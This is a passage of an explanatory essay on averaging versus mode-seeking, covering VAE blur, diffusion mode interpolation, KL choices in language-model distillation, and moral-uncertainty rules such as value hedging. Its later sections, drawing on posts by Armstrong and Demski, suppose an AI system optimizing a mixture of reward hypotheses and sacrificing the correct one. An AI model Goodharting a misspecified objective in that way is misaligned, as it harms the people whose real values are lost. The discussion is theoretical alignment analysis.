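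Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) reject the first explanation in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models*. A short code cannot keep every detail, so several different images share the same code. The decoder has to represent all of them with one bell curve of fixed width. As with any squared-error fit, the best centre is the average of those images, and the remaining error is their variance. When Zhao and colleagues trained a VAE on handwritten digits with a code of only two numbers, the fuzzy digits came from the codes where this variance was high.

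By this account, likelihood training should give sharp images if the images that share a code are nearly alike. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a model that builds an image in several steps. Each step receives the previous reconstruction and some new code, so fewer images remain possible. The pictures of faces and bedrooms became sharper over the steps, although the model still used squared error on pixels. They also worked out that the same objective leads to noisy images rather than blurry ones if the decoder gives each pixel an independent probability of being on or off, instead of a bell curve.

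Zhao and colleagues cite further support from Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), who used adversarial training, as in the video-prediction experiments, to train image generators on several divergences and found no major difference between the results. If mass-covering were enough to cause blur, the generators trained on mass-covering divergences should have produced visibly worse images. But adversarial training only approximates the intended divergence, and Li and Farnia later reported that standard adversarial objectives do behave differently on both artificial mixtures and images.

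The evidence favours Zhao and colleagues' main point, that maximum likelihood does not produce blur by itself. But once the output is restricted to a single bell curve, the objective places that curve at the average of the images rather than on one of them. Bredell and colleagues' remedy is consistent with this. They keep the likelihood objective but change the shape of the bell curve so that errors due to blur are penalised more heavily, and they report sharper images on three datasets.

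### Diffusion models can fill the gap too

A flexible model can still place samples between modes. Diffusion models, the noise-removing models behind some weather ensembles, can represent a very large number of modes. Yet Aithal and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found that they often generate samples between two nearby modes, where the training data have essentially none, and called this "mode interpolation". In one test, they used a one-dimensional mixture of bell curves and drew 100 million samples to see exactly where the extra ones fell.

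The cause appears to be smoothing in a different quantity, the score, which is what a diffusion model learns. The score is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, and it points from any position toward more probable outcomes. In the example with peaks at +3 and −3, the score is about −2.1 at −0.5 and +2.3 at +0.5, so samples on either side of zero move quickly away from it. A neural network tends to learn a more gradual change between those values, so the push away from zero is too weak and some samples remain in the gap between the peaks.

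Later work supports this explanation. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the stray samples to the same excessive smoothing and proposes sharpening the score between modes. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares learned scores with true scores, also links the errors to smoothness, and proposes another correction.

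Removing all the smoothing would create a different problem, because a model that learned the exact score of its training set would tend to reproduce the training images, as *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) explains. New images come from the mismatch between the learned score and the exact one, and often combine parts of existing examples. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every interpolation is an error, since users can deliberately steer a diffusion model toward combinations of attributes absent from the training data. A face with a half-smile is a good image even if every training face was either smiling or serious, whereas a hand halfway between two poses may have six fingers.

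### Distilling language models

Language models rarely blur in the literal sense, because there is no token halfway between "left" and "right". A mass-covering objective causes a different problem in text, because the model gives at least a little probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tens of thousands that make no sense in context. Aboulalaâ supposes that these implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. The chance of drawing at least one in a passage of 500 tokens is then 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or almost 100%, and everything after that token has to continue from it. This is one reason chatbots usually discard the least probable tokens before choosing one.

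In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Developers can choose between forward and reverse KL because the teacher can return a probability for any token, which lets them calculate both. Traditional distillation minimizes forward KL on text from a fixed dataset or from the teacher. In the newer "on-policy" form, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it, usually by minimizing reverse KL. Reverse KL also serves as a penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

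In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the teacher's uncertainty survives this process. They used entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and about 1 when it is choosing between nearly three equally likely ones. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student and gave both models competition mathematics problems. The teacher's entropy was at least 1 at 18.5% of tokens, while the student's was that high at only 6.8%. Such tokens often mark points where a solution could continue in several valid ways.

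They also found that reverse KL gave an unstable training signal when the teacher was uncertain. In a small simulation, the teacher was a five-mode distribution over 80 outcomes, and the student could sample only its ten most likely outcomes. The student's first choice changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and about 84 times with an uncertain one.

Their solution uses reverse KL for every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 (roughly 15–20% of tokens). They compared this with forward KL alone and reverse KL alone, using text generated by the student in all three cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

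| Mathematics test | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse KL plus selective forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 67.20 | 67.76 | 68.73 |
| AMC23 | 38.44 | 39.06 | 41.88 |
| AIME24 | 9.17 | 8.33 | 10.42 |
| AIME25 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 5.83 |

Forward KL and reverse KL alone differ by less than 1.3 points on every test, and neither is always better. Combining them gives the best score on three of the four tests. The advantage is clearer when one correct answer in eight attempts is enough. On MATH500, the combination then reaches 87.6%, compared with 85.0% for forward KL and 84.8% for reverse KL. This would be expected if the combination preserves more ways of solving a problem. However, several of these gaps are small, and the AIME tests have only 30 problems each.

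Two other recent methods also mix forward and reverse KL. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, use a generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence with a setting that shifts it between the two. They apply it mainly where the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident, whereas Jin and colleagues add forward KL where the teacher is uncertain. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, compare the student with a mixture of 75% the teacher's distribution and 25% the student's own. Their student averaged 0.436 over nine benchmarks, compared with 0.423 for ordinary forward-KL distillation and 0.424 for the student before distillation. Both methods also change other parts of training, such as KDFP training the student to match the teacher's internal activations, so their gains cannot be credited to the divergence alone.

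The example of one bell curve fitted to two peaks explains only part of these results. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent studies often find reverse KL better than forward KL, but argues that mode-seeking does not fully explain the size of the gap. Unlike a single bell curve, a student model can give substantial probability to many tokens at each step, but it lacks the capacity to match the teacher in every context.

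If that shortfall is large enough, reverse KL can stop being mode-seeking. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that reverse KL makes the student more certain than the teacher until the gap between the two models becomes too large, after which it acts like forward KL and makes the student less certain. This reversal appeared in small artificial experiments with many contexts or a very diverse teacher, where distillation is unlikely to help much. In experiments with large language models, reverse KL did not raise the student's average entropy.

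## Hedging across value hypotheses, picking one, and drawing lots

A system that is unsure of a fact can answer with the mean of the possibilities, with the most likely one, or with a random draw. Similarly, an agent that is unsure what is good can weigh all its value hypotheses together, act on the most credible one, or choose one by lot, with chances equal to its credences. Weighing them together is value hedging, and whether it leads to a compromise depends on the shape of the utility functions.

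### Three rules for an uncertain agent

Value hedging gives an option A the score

EC(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × Uᵢ(A),

where P(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in hypothesis i and Uᵢ(A) is the utility of A according to that hypothesis. EC stands for expected choiceworthiness, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates sustained interest in the subject to Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and lists Lockhart, Andrew Sepielli and William MacAskill among those who have defended versions of this rule. Their case rests largely on consistency. As *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes it, if maximising expected utility is rational for someone who is unsure about the facts, then maximising expected choiceworthiness is rational for someone who is unsure about morality.

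The question dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Jansenist theologians held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Some of their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

Acting on the most credible hypothesis alone is known as "My Favorite Theory". It is attractive because it doesn't require comparing one theory's utilities with another's. But suppose someone is 49% confident that animals of some species matter morally, and can give a human a very slight benefit by doing those animals massive harm. Under My Favorite Theory, they should harm the animals, which seems reckless.

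The rule also depends on how the agent counts its hypotheses. In the river valley, suppose the agent splits the reserve hypothesis into a wetland version and a woodland version, with a credence of 0.3 in each. Farming, at 0.4, then becomes the favourite, although the agent is no more confident in it than before. The highest mode of a distribution moves in the same way when one peak splits in two. Neither hedging nor a lottery has this problem, because the two versions still have a combined weight of 0.6. Johan Gustafsson defended My Favorite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014 but gave it up in 2022, after finding that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

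"My Favorite Option" is a variant that chooses the act with the highest probability of being right, which is the sum of the credences of all the theories on which it is right. It too ignores how wrong an act might be, and its choices between pairs of acts can form a cycle. Suppose an agent finds three theories equally credible, and they rank three acts as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

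### The three rules on the line

On the line from the earlier example, the reserve hypothesis has its ideal at +3 and the farm hypothesis at −3. The table gives the expected utility of three choices under three assumptions about how utility falls with distance from the ideal. Higher numbers are better, so −8.64 is better than −14.4.

| Utility according to each hypothesis | Compromise at 0.6 | Favourite hypothesis (+3) | Lottery between +3 and −3 |
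|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance from the ideal | −8.64 | −14.4 | −17.28 |
| Minus the distance from the ideal | −2.88 | −2.4 | −2.88 |
| 1 within a distance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

With squared distance, hedging selects the compromise at 0.6. The lottery's expected loss is twice as large, for the same reason that a random draw from the posterior has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. With plain distance, hedging selects +3, as My Favorite Theory does. In the last row, hedging selects +3 or any other point within 1 of it. The compromise is worthless in that case because it is 2.4 from one ideal and 3.6 from the other.

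The lottery does worse than the compromise in the first row, ties with it in the second and beats it in the third. When utility is concave, as with minus the squared distance, the average of several outcomes is worth at least as much under each hypothesis as a gamble between them. Under the reserve hypothesis, the compromise loses 2.4² = 5.76 and the lottery loses 0.4 × 36 = 14.4. Under the farm hypothesis, the losses are 12.96 and 21.6, so even under this less credible hypothesis, the compromise is better than a 40% chance of the ideal outcome. With plain distance, utility changes at a constant rate between the two ideals, so the gamble and its average are equally good under each hypothesis. In the last row, the lottery is better because it has a chance of success, while the compromise is certain to fail.

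Averaging utilities therefore gives the same answer as averaging ideals when each utility is minus the squared distance. Even then, the two hypotheses must have equally steep losses. If each loss is multiplied by its own constant k, hedging selects

x = (0.6 × k₁ × 3 − 0.4 × k₂ × 3) / (0.6 × k₁ + 0.4 × k₂).

With k₁ = k₂, this is 0.6. If losses under the farm hypothesis are three times as steep, the choice moves to −1, closer to the farmland ideal, even though the credences are the same.

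### Dividing one valley

The same decision looks more natural as the division of a limited resource. Let s be the share of the valley that becomes a reserve, and suppose that each hypothesis gives a utility of 0 to getting none of the land and 1 to getting all of it. If u is the utility of a share, hedging maximizes

0.6 × u(s) + 0.4 × u(1 − s).

| Utility of a share | All reserve | 60% reserve, 40% farm | Even split | Lottery for the whole valley | Best choice |
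|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.60 | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.52 | 69% reserve, 31% farm (0.721) |
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | All reserve |
| Squared | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.52 | All reserve |
| 1 for at least 70% of the land, otherwise 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | At least 70% reserve |

The values for the full reserve and the lottery do not change from row to row, because they depend only on the utility of getting everything or nothing. The values of the compromises range from 0 to more than 0.7.

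The 69/31 split comes from setting the two marginal gains equal, so that moving a hectare from one use to the other no longer helps. For the square root this requires the two shares to be in the ratio (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. More generally, if utility is the share raised to a power a below 1, the ratio is

(0.6/0.4)^(1/(1−a)).

When a is 0.9, the utility is nearly linear, the ratio is about 58, and the farm gets less than 2% of the valley. As a approaches 0, the split approaches 60/40, which is also the exact result for logarithmic utility and another case in which hedging agrees with averaging the ideals. With all of these utilities, both uses get some land, because the gain from a little more land grows without limit as a share approaches zero. With a more mildly concave utility, a hypothesis with a credence of 40% can get nothing. If the first hectare a hypothesis receives is worth less than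 one and a half times as much as the last, the whole valley becomes a reserve.

A compromise can also still work when utility has a threshold. If wild animals and a viable farm each needed only 40% of the valley, an even split would fully satisfy both hypotheses and score 1, compared with 0.6 for a full reserve. An even split is worthless only when both minimums are above one half.

Which of these shapes real values have is partly an ethical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that more of the same good usually benefits one person less and less, but that this doesn't apply to helping more people. Saving a third person's life does not seem to count for less because the rescuer has already saved two. If two hypotheses disagree about whom to save and each is linear in the number of lives, hedging puts the whole budget into one group. Expected utility theory allows a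 way around this, because utility can be any increasing function of the good that a theory recognizes. Someone who thinks an agent should be cautious about moral risk could use a concave function of lives saved, but would need to explain why later lives should count for less.

### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong's post *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that acts over time. (Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.) A robot stands on a row of three squares and can stay put or move one square left or right each turn. One reward function gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot is 50.1% confident that the left reward is correct and 49.9% confident that the right one is, and it can't learn more about which is correct.

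The robot should go left and stay there, which gives an expected reward of 0.501 per turn. If it walked back and forth, it would spend half its turns on the centre square, which earns nothing under either reward, and its expected reward would be only 0.25 per turn. Changing sides once, halfway through, would still waste a turn, and the robot would spend some of its turns on the slightly worse square instead of the better one.

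Armstrong argues that an agent who cared only about the right square could endorse the policy in advance, even though it seems wrong for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to make one reward function irrelevant. Suppose this agent knows that the robot will be unsure between two such rewards, but not which will have the higher credence. Maximizing the likelier reward gives the agent an even chance of getting everything it wants, for an expected reward of 0.5 per turn, compared with 0.25 from walking back and forth. The agent would object only after learning that its own reward has the lower credence.

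This defence assumes that the correct reward function is equally likely to have the higher or the lower credence. Armstrong thinks the assumption often fails because learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses and human values are complicated. In an extreme case, the correct reward function is not among the robot's hypotheses. He considers this the hardest to meet of the conditions he lists for trusting a hedging agent.

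He then makes the rewards diminish, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1. He calls this almost linear, and doubling a stay of a million turns does still multiply the total reward by about 1.9. He also has the robot discount later turns, as though the experiment might end at any moment. As long as neither credence is zero, the best policy now returns to both sides infinitely often, because the value of another turn on one side keeps shrinking towards zero and walking to the other side must eventually become worthwhile.

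The robot can take a very long time to leave the left square. With credences of 99% and 1%, it has no reason to leave while 0.99/(ln n + 1) is above 0.01, which is the case for more than 10⁴² turns. So although slightly diminishing returns change the optimal policy, they may make no practical difference to a hypothesis with low credence.

The last change is to add squares where both rewards are positive. One gives 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right reward, and another gives the reverse. The robot now does best by standing on the square that slightly favours the left reward:

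0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.600,

compared with 0.501 on the far left. This shared square is best on neither hypothesis, yet it remains the right choice until the credence in the left reward passes 62.5%. It has little in common with the centre square of the original row. That square is literally halfway between the two ideals and is worth nothing on either.

Hedging takes every hypothesis into account, but it does not protect any of them from loss. In another of Armstrong's examples, a square gives a reward of 1.5 under the left hypothesis and −0.1 under the right one. Its expected value is about 0.70, so the robot goes there, even though doing nothing would have been better under the right hypothesis.

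He explains these differences by the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of options where one hypothesis's utility can't be raised without lowering another's. In the valley, square-root utilities give a boundary that bulges outward like a quarter circle, and linear utilities give a straight line. If the agent's credence in the reserve falls from 51% to 49%, the reserve shrinks from 52% to 48% of the valley with square-root utilities. With linear utilities, the whole valley changes from reserve to farmland. When a hedging agent with linear hypotheses has nearly equal credences, its choice is therefore very sensitive to small errors in them.

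### Best on no hypothesis, or worthless on all of them

Jackson's 1991 case of the three drugs shows why an option shouldn't be rejected just because no hypothesis ranks it first. Jill knows that drug A is a partial cure, and that one of drugs B and C would cure her patient completely while the other would kill the patient, but she doesn't know which is which. If she followed the rule of picking the drug most likely to be the best, she would exclude A and toss a coin between B and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would blame her for prescribing either B or C, even if she happened to choose the cure.

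The entry distinguishes two senses of "ought". Relative to the facts, Jill ought to prescribe the perfect cure, whichever drug that is, but relative to her beliefs or evidence, she ought to prescribe A. The same distinction applies to Susan, who was unsure whether chimpanzee welfare matters and chose a compromise that was slightly wrong on either view.

Now suppose that Jill tries to compromise by giving half a dose of B and half a dose of C, and that half a dose of the poison is enough to kill. This mixture really is an average of the two drugs, and the patient dies whichever one is the cure. Its utility is −100 in both cases, whereas A's is 90 in both. Neither A nor the mixture can be the best treatment, but describing both as "in between" leaves out how much better A is in each case.

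Value hedging never chooses the mixture. If one option is better than another under some hypothesis with positive credence, and at least as good under all the rest, its weighted average utility is higher. For the same reason, hedging never leaves the robot on the centre square, and never selects 0.6 on the line when only outcomes within 1 of an ideal count. Averaging the outcomes can lead to any of these results because it does not use the utilities.

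### What a lottery can and cannot add

A lottery's expected choiceworthiness is a weighted average of the expected choiceworthiness of its options, so it is never higher than that of the best option. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, notes that a lottery is also never better than its best option under at least one well-known theory that allows risk aversion. An agent that follows the hedging rule therefore has no positive reason to draw lots, except to break a tie.

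Drawing lots does have two advantages over other rules. First, like My Favorite Theory, it needs only credences and no comparison between the scales of different hypotheses, but it also gives less credible hypotheses a chance of being followed. Second, it can approximate a division of resources when there are many similar decisions. Suppose an agent must assign a hundred valleys to reserves or farms, and splitting a valley makes it useless for both. If each hypothesis's utility is the square root of the number of valleys it receives, a separate draw for each valley has an expected utility of about 7.17, compared with 7.21 for deliberately assigning 69 valleys to reserves and 31 to farms. Making them all reserves gives 6, and a single draw for all hundred gives 5.2. The separate draws do well because they spread the valleys between the two uses.

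Russell uses a related point to criticize hedging. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker with a utility of 32 or bet it on a fair coin flip to win a mug with a utility of 96. The gamble is worth 48 under ordinary expected utility theory and ¼ × 96 = 24 under a risk-averse theory that squares the probability of winning. Rita finds the two theories equally credible, so if she hedges, the gamble is worth 36 and she should take it.

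Then an oracle offers to tell Rita which theory is correct. She would gamble if it named the ordinary theory and keep the sticker if it named the risk-averse one, so under each theory the offer is just a lottery between gambling and keeping the sticker. Its value is 40 under the ordinary theory and 22 under the risk-averse one, for an average of 31. Gambling and keeping the sticker are both worth more on average, so if Rita hedges, she should decline the offer, even though it seems good.

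Russell considers a repair that counts each theory's valuation only in the cases where that theory is correct. Consulting the oracle then scores (48 + 32)/2 = 40, and Rita should accept. However, he also proves that a preference for learning moral and other normative truths is in general inconsistent with a preference for learning facts, so the repair has a drawback. The problem arises when the agent is unsure how to handle risk. It does not affect the valley, where both hypotheses use ordinary expected utility and disagree only about what the land is for.

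### Do rival hypotheses share a scale?

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject any rule that bases what people ought to do on their moral beliefs. They hold that it depends instead on the true moral principles and on people's beliefs about the facts. Weatherson argues that people who hedge care about doing whatever turns out to be right, when they should care about the things that matter, such as other people's welfare. Harman argues that if moral beliefs determined what someone ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't. Defenders of hedging reply that nobody can look up the true principles, and that doing what one believes is right has some merit. Weatherson also objects that moral uncertainty leads to a regress, because an agent can be unsure whether to hedge or to follow a favourite theory, and then unsure how to handle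 that uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Trammell has shown that the competing rules converge on one ranking as the regress continues, but only under fairly strong assumptions.

A more common objection is that the question is legitimate but hedging cannot answer it. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of similar rules. He suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories.

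In his earlier thesis, *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, Nissan-Rozen (2011) explains that this difficulty arises because a theory's rankings, even of gambles, determine its utilities only up to an affine transformation. Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by 3 and adding 10 would leave its rankings unchanged but triple its weight in a sum with another theory. Something other than the rankings has to determine how the two scales compare.

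The shape of a utility function does not have this problem, since rescaling cannot make a concave utility linear or convex. If someone prefers half the valley for certain to a coin toss for all of it, then half the valley has more than half the utility of the whole for them, on any scale. Several of the earlier results therefore hold even if the hypotheses have no common scale. With concave utilities, the compromise at 0.6 is better than the lottery under each hypothesis, and Jill's mixture is worse than drug A in both cases. The scale does affect the choice between a full reserve and a full farm, and the exact position of a compromise.

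Nissan-Rozen thinks a more urgent problem arises within a single theory. Most people are sure that saving a life is better than slightly improving someone's well-being, but they cannot say how many slight improvements would outweigh a life. Their judgements in such cases are often inconsistent, and then no utility function fits them, however it is scaled. This threatens the method because evaluating compromises depends most on judging how much better one option is than another. An agent cannot tell whether 60% of a valley is nearly as good as all of it or nearly worthless if the hypothesis itself assigns it no stable value.

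Supporters of hedging have proposed several ways to compare scales. Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large for every theory. The valley calculations did this when they gave each hypothesis a range from 0 to 1. But the method rescales for each decision, so a theory gets the same range whether the choice matters enormously or hardly at all by its standards. Sepielli showed that this can lead to a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory. Equalizing each theory's range over all possible options would avoid the inconsistency, but it doesn't work for theories such as classical utilitarianism that have no upper or lower limit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord suggest equalizing the variance instead. This works for at least some unlimited theories, but it requires a way to weight the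 infinitely many possible options, and no weighting is obviously neutral.

In their book on moral uncertainty, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord favour another approach, in which all moral theories assign degrees of choiceworthiness on one universal scale. Critics doubt that rival theories share a scale, or that there could be evidence about whether they do. If two theories rank every act and outcome identically but one assigns numbers twice as large, it is hard to see what would count in favour of one over the other.

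Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, makes a more limited claim. His character Clara is certain that pleasure has moral value and unsure whether beauty does too. If she is sure that a unit of pleasure is worth the same either way, she can use it to measure everything else. Let p be her credence that only pleasure matters, and let a unit of beauty be the amount that equals one unit of pleasure if beauty does matter. The expected value of an option is then

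units of pleasure + (1 − p) × units of beauty.

Suppose one option gives 10 units of pleasure and no beauty, while another gives 8 of each. With p = 0.7, the second option is worth 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.4, so Clara should choose it. With p = 0.8, it is worth 9.6, so she should choose the first. Tarsney adds that two theories with no shared good can be compared through a third. A theory that values only pleasure and one that values only knowledge can both be measured against a theory that values both, as long as Clara gives that third theory some credence.

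He acknowledges that a shared good is not always enough. Clara might think that if only pleasure matters, it matters as an objective fact, but that if other things matter too, they all matter only because people happen to care about them. She would then have no reason to think that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both views. His method also offers little help to an agent divided between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing. If such an agent decided to kill one person only when this would save at least seven, nothing seems to explain why the number should be seven instead of six or twelve.

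Tarsney nevertheless has a good answer to anyone who rejects hedging entirely, which is that if only some comparisons make sense, an agent should hedge in those cases. This answer fits the valley better than the choice about killing. The two hypotheses about land use may assign the same value to clean water for the people downstream, and we can then measure the value each assigns to its preferred use against that of clean water. Where theories only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, several philosophers have proposed treating the theories like voters and combining their rankings by a voting rule.

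An agent that hedges without a sound comparison between hypotheses can make large errors, and their size again depends on the shape of the utilities. Suppose the farm hypothesis should count for twice as much per unit, so that the weights 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.6 and 0.8. With linear utilities, the valley goes from all reserve to all farm. With square roots, the reserve shrinks from 69% to 36%. Strongly concave utilities soften a moderate error of scale but not an extreme one. Even with square roots, a hypothesis with a credence of only 1% and stakes a thousand times larger would be given 99% of the valley. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bounding the utilities is one way to prevent it, but that has strange effects too. If the utility of saving lives is bounded, there is some number of lives so large that saving them with probability p is better than saving any finite number with probability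 0.99p.

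## Does the blurry average carry over to values? The argument premise by premise

The comparison between blurred predictions and conflicting values rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A mean-seeking learner that faces separate modes gives an output between them.
2. A system that combines conflicting values also gives an output between their ideals.
3. An outcome between two ideals is worth little under either.

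If all three are true, such a system produces outcomes that nobody values.

The claim about learners holds under squared error whenever a model must give a single answer, as Bishop's robot arm and GraphCast's storms showed. The claim about systems that combine values is less clear, because "combining" can mean different procedures, and not all of them resemble regression. A town that asks its residents for their preferred speed limits and adopts the average is doing something like regression. It could instead ask how satisfied each resident would be with each possible limit, and adopt the one with the highest average satisfaction.

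### Averaging outcomes or averaging utilities

Value hedging works like the survey of satisfaction. It agrees with regression when every utility is minus the squared distance from an ideal, as on the line between +3 and −3, and this is true for any number of hypotheses. With other utilities hedging and regression can give very different answers, and a short proof shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that no utility is ever negative and that a blurred outcome b is worth 0 under every hypothesis. Its score is then Σ wᵢ × 0 = 0, where wᵢ is the agent's credence in hypothesis i. Now suppose that some other available outcome x has a positive utility under at least one hypothesis, j, in which the agent has some credence. Since none of the other terms can be negative,

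Σ wᵢUᵢ(x) ≥ wⱼUⱼ(x) > 0.

So x has a higher score than b. An agent that hedges exactly therefore never chooses a worthless outcome when another available outcome has value under at least one credible hypothesis. Regression lacks this protection, so a cloned steering policy can drive into an obstacle that every demonstration avoided.

The proof needs the condition about negative utilities. Suppose an option is worth 1 under a hypothesis with a credence of 0.6 and −3 under one with a credence of 0.4. Its score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so if doing nothing is worth 0 under both hypotheses, the agent should do nothing. That outcome is worthless in one sense, but it avoids a serious harm. The zero point has no special meaning, because adding a constant to a utility function changes no choices. The proof rules out an outcome that is the worst available under every hypothesis.

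It also doesn't rule out outcomes that are nearly worthless. Suppose there are ten equally credible hypotheses, and the ideal outcome for each is worth 1 under that hypothesis and 0 under the other nine. Each ideal has an average value of 0.1, so the agent would choose a compromise worth 0.11 under every hypothesis instead. With a hundred such hypotheses, a compromise worth 0.011 would be enough. The agent has made no mistake, since any of the ideals would probably turn out to be worth nothing, but the result looks much like a blur. With only two hypotheses, the outcome can't be this poor. If the best available outcome is worth 1 under each, the chosen outcome has an average value of at least 0.5, because the more credible hypothesis's ideal already has at least that.

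### How a worthless compromise can come back

Exact hedging requires the correct utility functions, and an engineer may well write down the wrong ones. Smooth, concave functions are convenient because an optimizer can improve a choice in small steps. In the river valley, hedging with square-root utilities gave 69% of the land to the reserve and 31% to the farm. Suppose each use actually needs at least 70% of the valley to be worth anything. The reserve then falls short by less than one percentage point and the farm by far more, so the split is worth nothing under either hypothesis. The agent has chosen the best option according to its utility functions, which wrongly treat most of a reserve as nearly as good as a whole one.

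Restricting an agent's outputs has a similar effect. Suppose an agent on the line can only choose a point to aim at, and lands around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. Landing within 1 of +3 is worth 1 under a hypothesis with credence 0.6, and landing within 1 of −3 is worth 1 under another with credence 0.4. Aiming at +3 has an expected utility of 0.145. The best aim is at about 1.2, with an expected utility of 0.153, even though landing exactly there is worth nothing. The agent still hedges correctly between its available policies, but each scatters outcomes so widely that aiming between the targets is slightly better than aiming at one. With much more precise aim, the agent would choose a point close to +3.

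Preference data can also lack the necessary information. If people report only which of two outcomes they prefer, a learner may be unable to tell whether they find a compromise almost as good as their ideal or almost worthless.

### Demski's objection

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) describes another danger, that an outcome might score well on average and still be terrible under the correct hypothesis. Demski was answering Armstrong's claim that an agent can largely avoid Goodhart's law by spreading its credence over many possible utility functions instead of trusting one. Demski asks why, if it is unsafe to optimize a slightly wrong utility function, it would be safe to optimize a weighted mixture of such functions, since the mixture is itself a slightly wrong utility function. The mixture may be closer to the truth, and so withstand more optimization before it leads to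 bad results, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree.

The protection from hedging is also weaker than it may appear. A credence of 10% does not reserve 10% of the resources for a hypothesis. It only sets the rate at which the agent trades value under that hypothesis for value under the others. Suppose every utility runs from 0 to 1, and the agent has a credence of w in the correct hypothesis. It can switch to an option that loses the full 1 under the correct hypothesis and gains g under all the others. The switch raises the average utility if

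(1 − w) × g > w, or g > w/(1 − w).

Since the gain g cannot be more than 1, the agent never makes this switch when the credence w is at least one half. With a credence of 0.4, it switches for any gain above 0.67, and with a credence of 0.1, it switches for any gain above 0.11. This is the reasoning behind Demski's estimate that a hypothesis needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any consideration.

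This failure is close to the opposite of blurring. The chosen outcome may be excellent under nine hypotheses out of ten and fail under the tenth, just as a mode-seeking model can fit one peak very well and miss another.

Demski does not expect the worst case to be typical. Hypotheses with substantial credence should overlap, because they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. The discussion under the post explains why overlap may not be enough. The hypotheses agree most closely about plans similar to those people have already judged, and can differ widely about unfamiliar ones. There are many more unfamiliar plans, so a powerful optimizer is likely to find some that score extremely well under most hypotheses. Such a plan may be chosen even though other hypotheses rate it very badly.

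### Paperclips, staples and steep losses

In an example from the comments on Demski's post, an AI system is 50% confident that it should make as many paperclips as possible and 50% confident that it should make as many staples as possible. With linear utilities, every split of its material between paperclips and staples has the same expected value, including all of one and none of the other, so the system has no reason to turn half its material into each. An object that works as both (a "stapleclip") might be better, but only if it does not use too much material.

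If there is enough metal for N paperclips or N staples, making only paperclips has an expected utility of N/2. If a stapleclip needs k times as much metal, the system can make N/k of them, and each one counts in full under both hypotheses. Stapleclips are therefore better when k is below 2. When k is above 2, the system does best to gamble on a single product. It has no reason to make an object halfway between the two shapes that neither holds paper nor fastens it, however little metal it takes.

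Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies only if the correct utility is roughly linear in resources. The inequality above compares two options. When utility is concave, there is usually a third option, which gives the less credible hypothesis a small share of the resources and preserves some of its value. If the agent has a credence of 10% in farming and utility is the square root of the share of land, the farm gets only 1.2% of the valley under hedging but achieves 11% of its possible value. If utility is the share raised to the power 0.1, which rises much more steeply at first, the farm gets 8% of the valley and achieves 78% of its possible value. Armstrong added that "resources" was shorthand, and that he had in mind a utility close to the minimum of several features, so that losing any one of them greatly reduces utility.

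He had worked through such a case in an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, and spending an amount on a variable raises it from zero to the square root of that amount. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it does not know which 100. If its utility is the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, raising them to about 14, and ignores the rest. If its utility is the average of all 105 variables that people care about, it spends something on every variable. Each known variable then works out to about 8.2 and each of the others to about 0.8.

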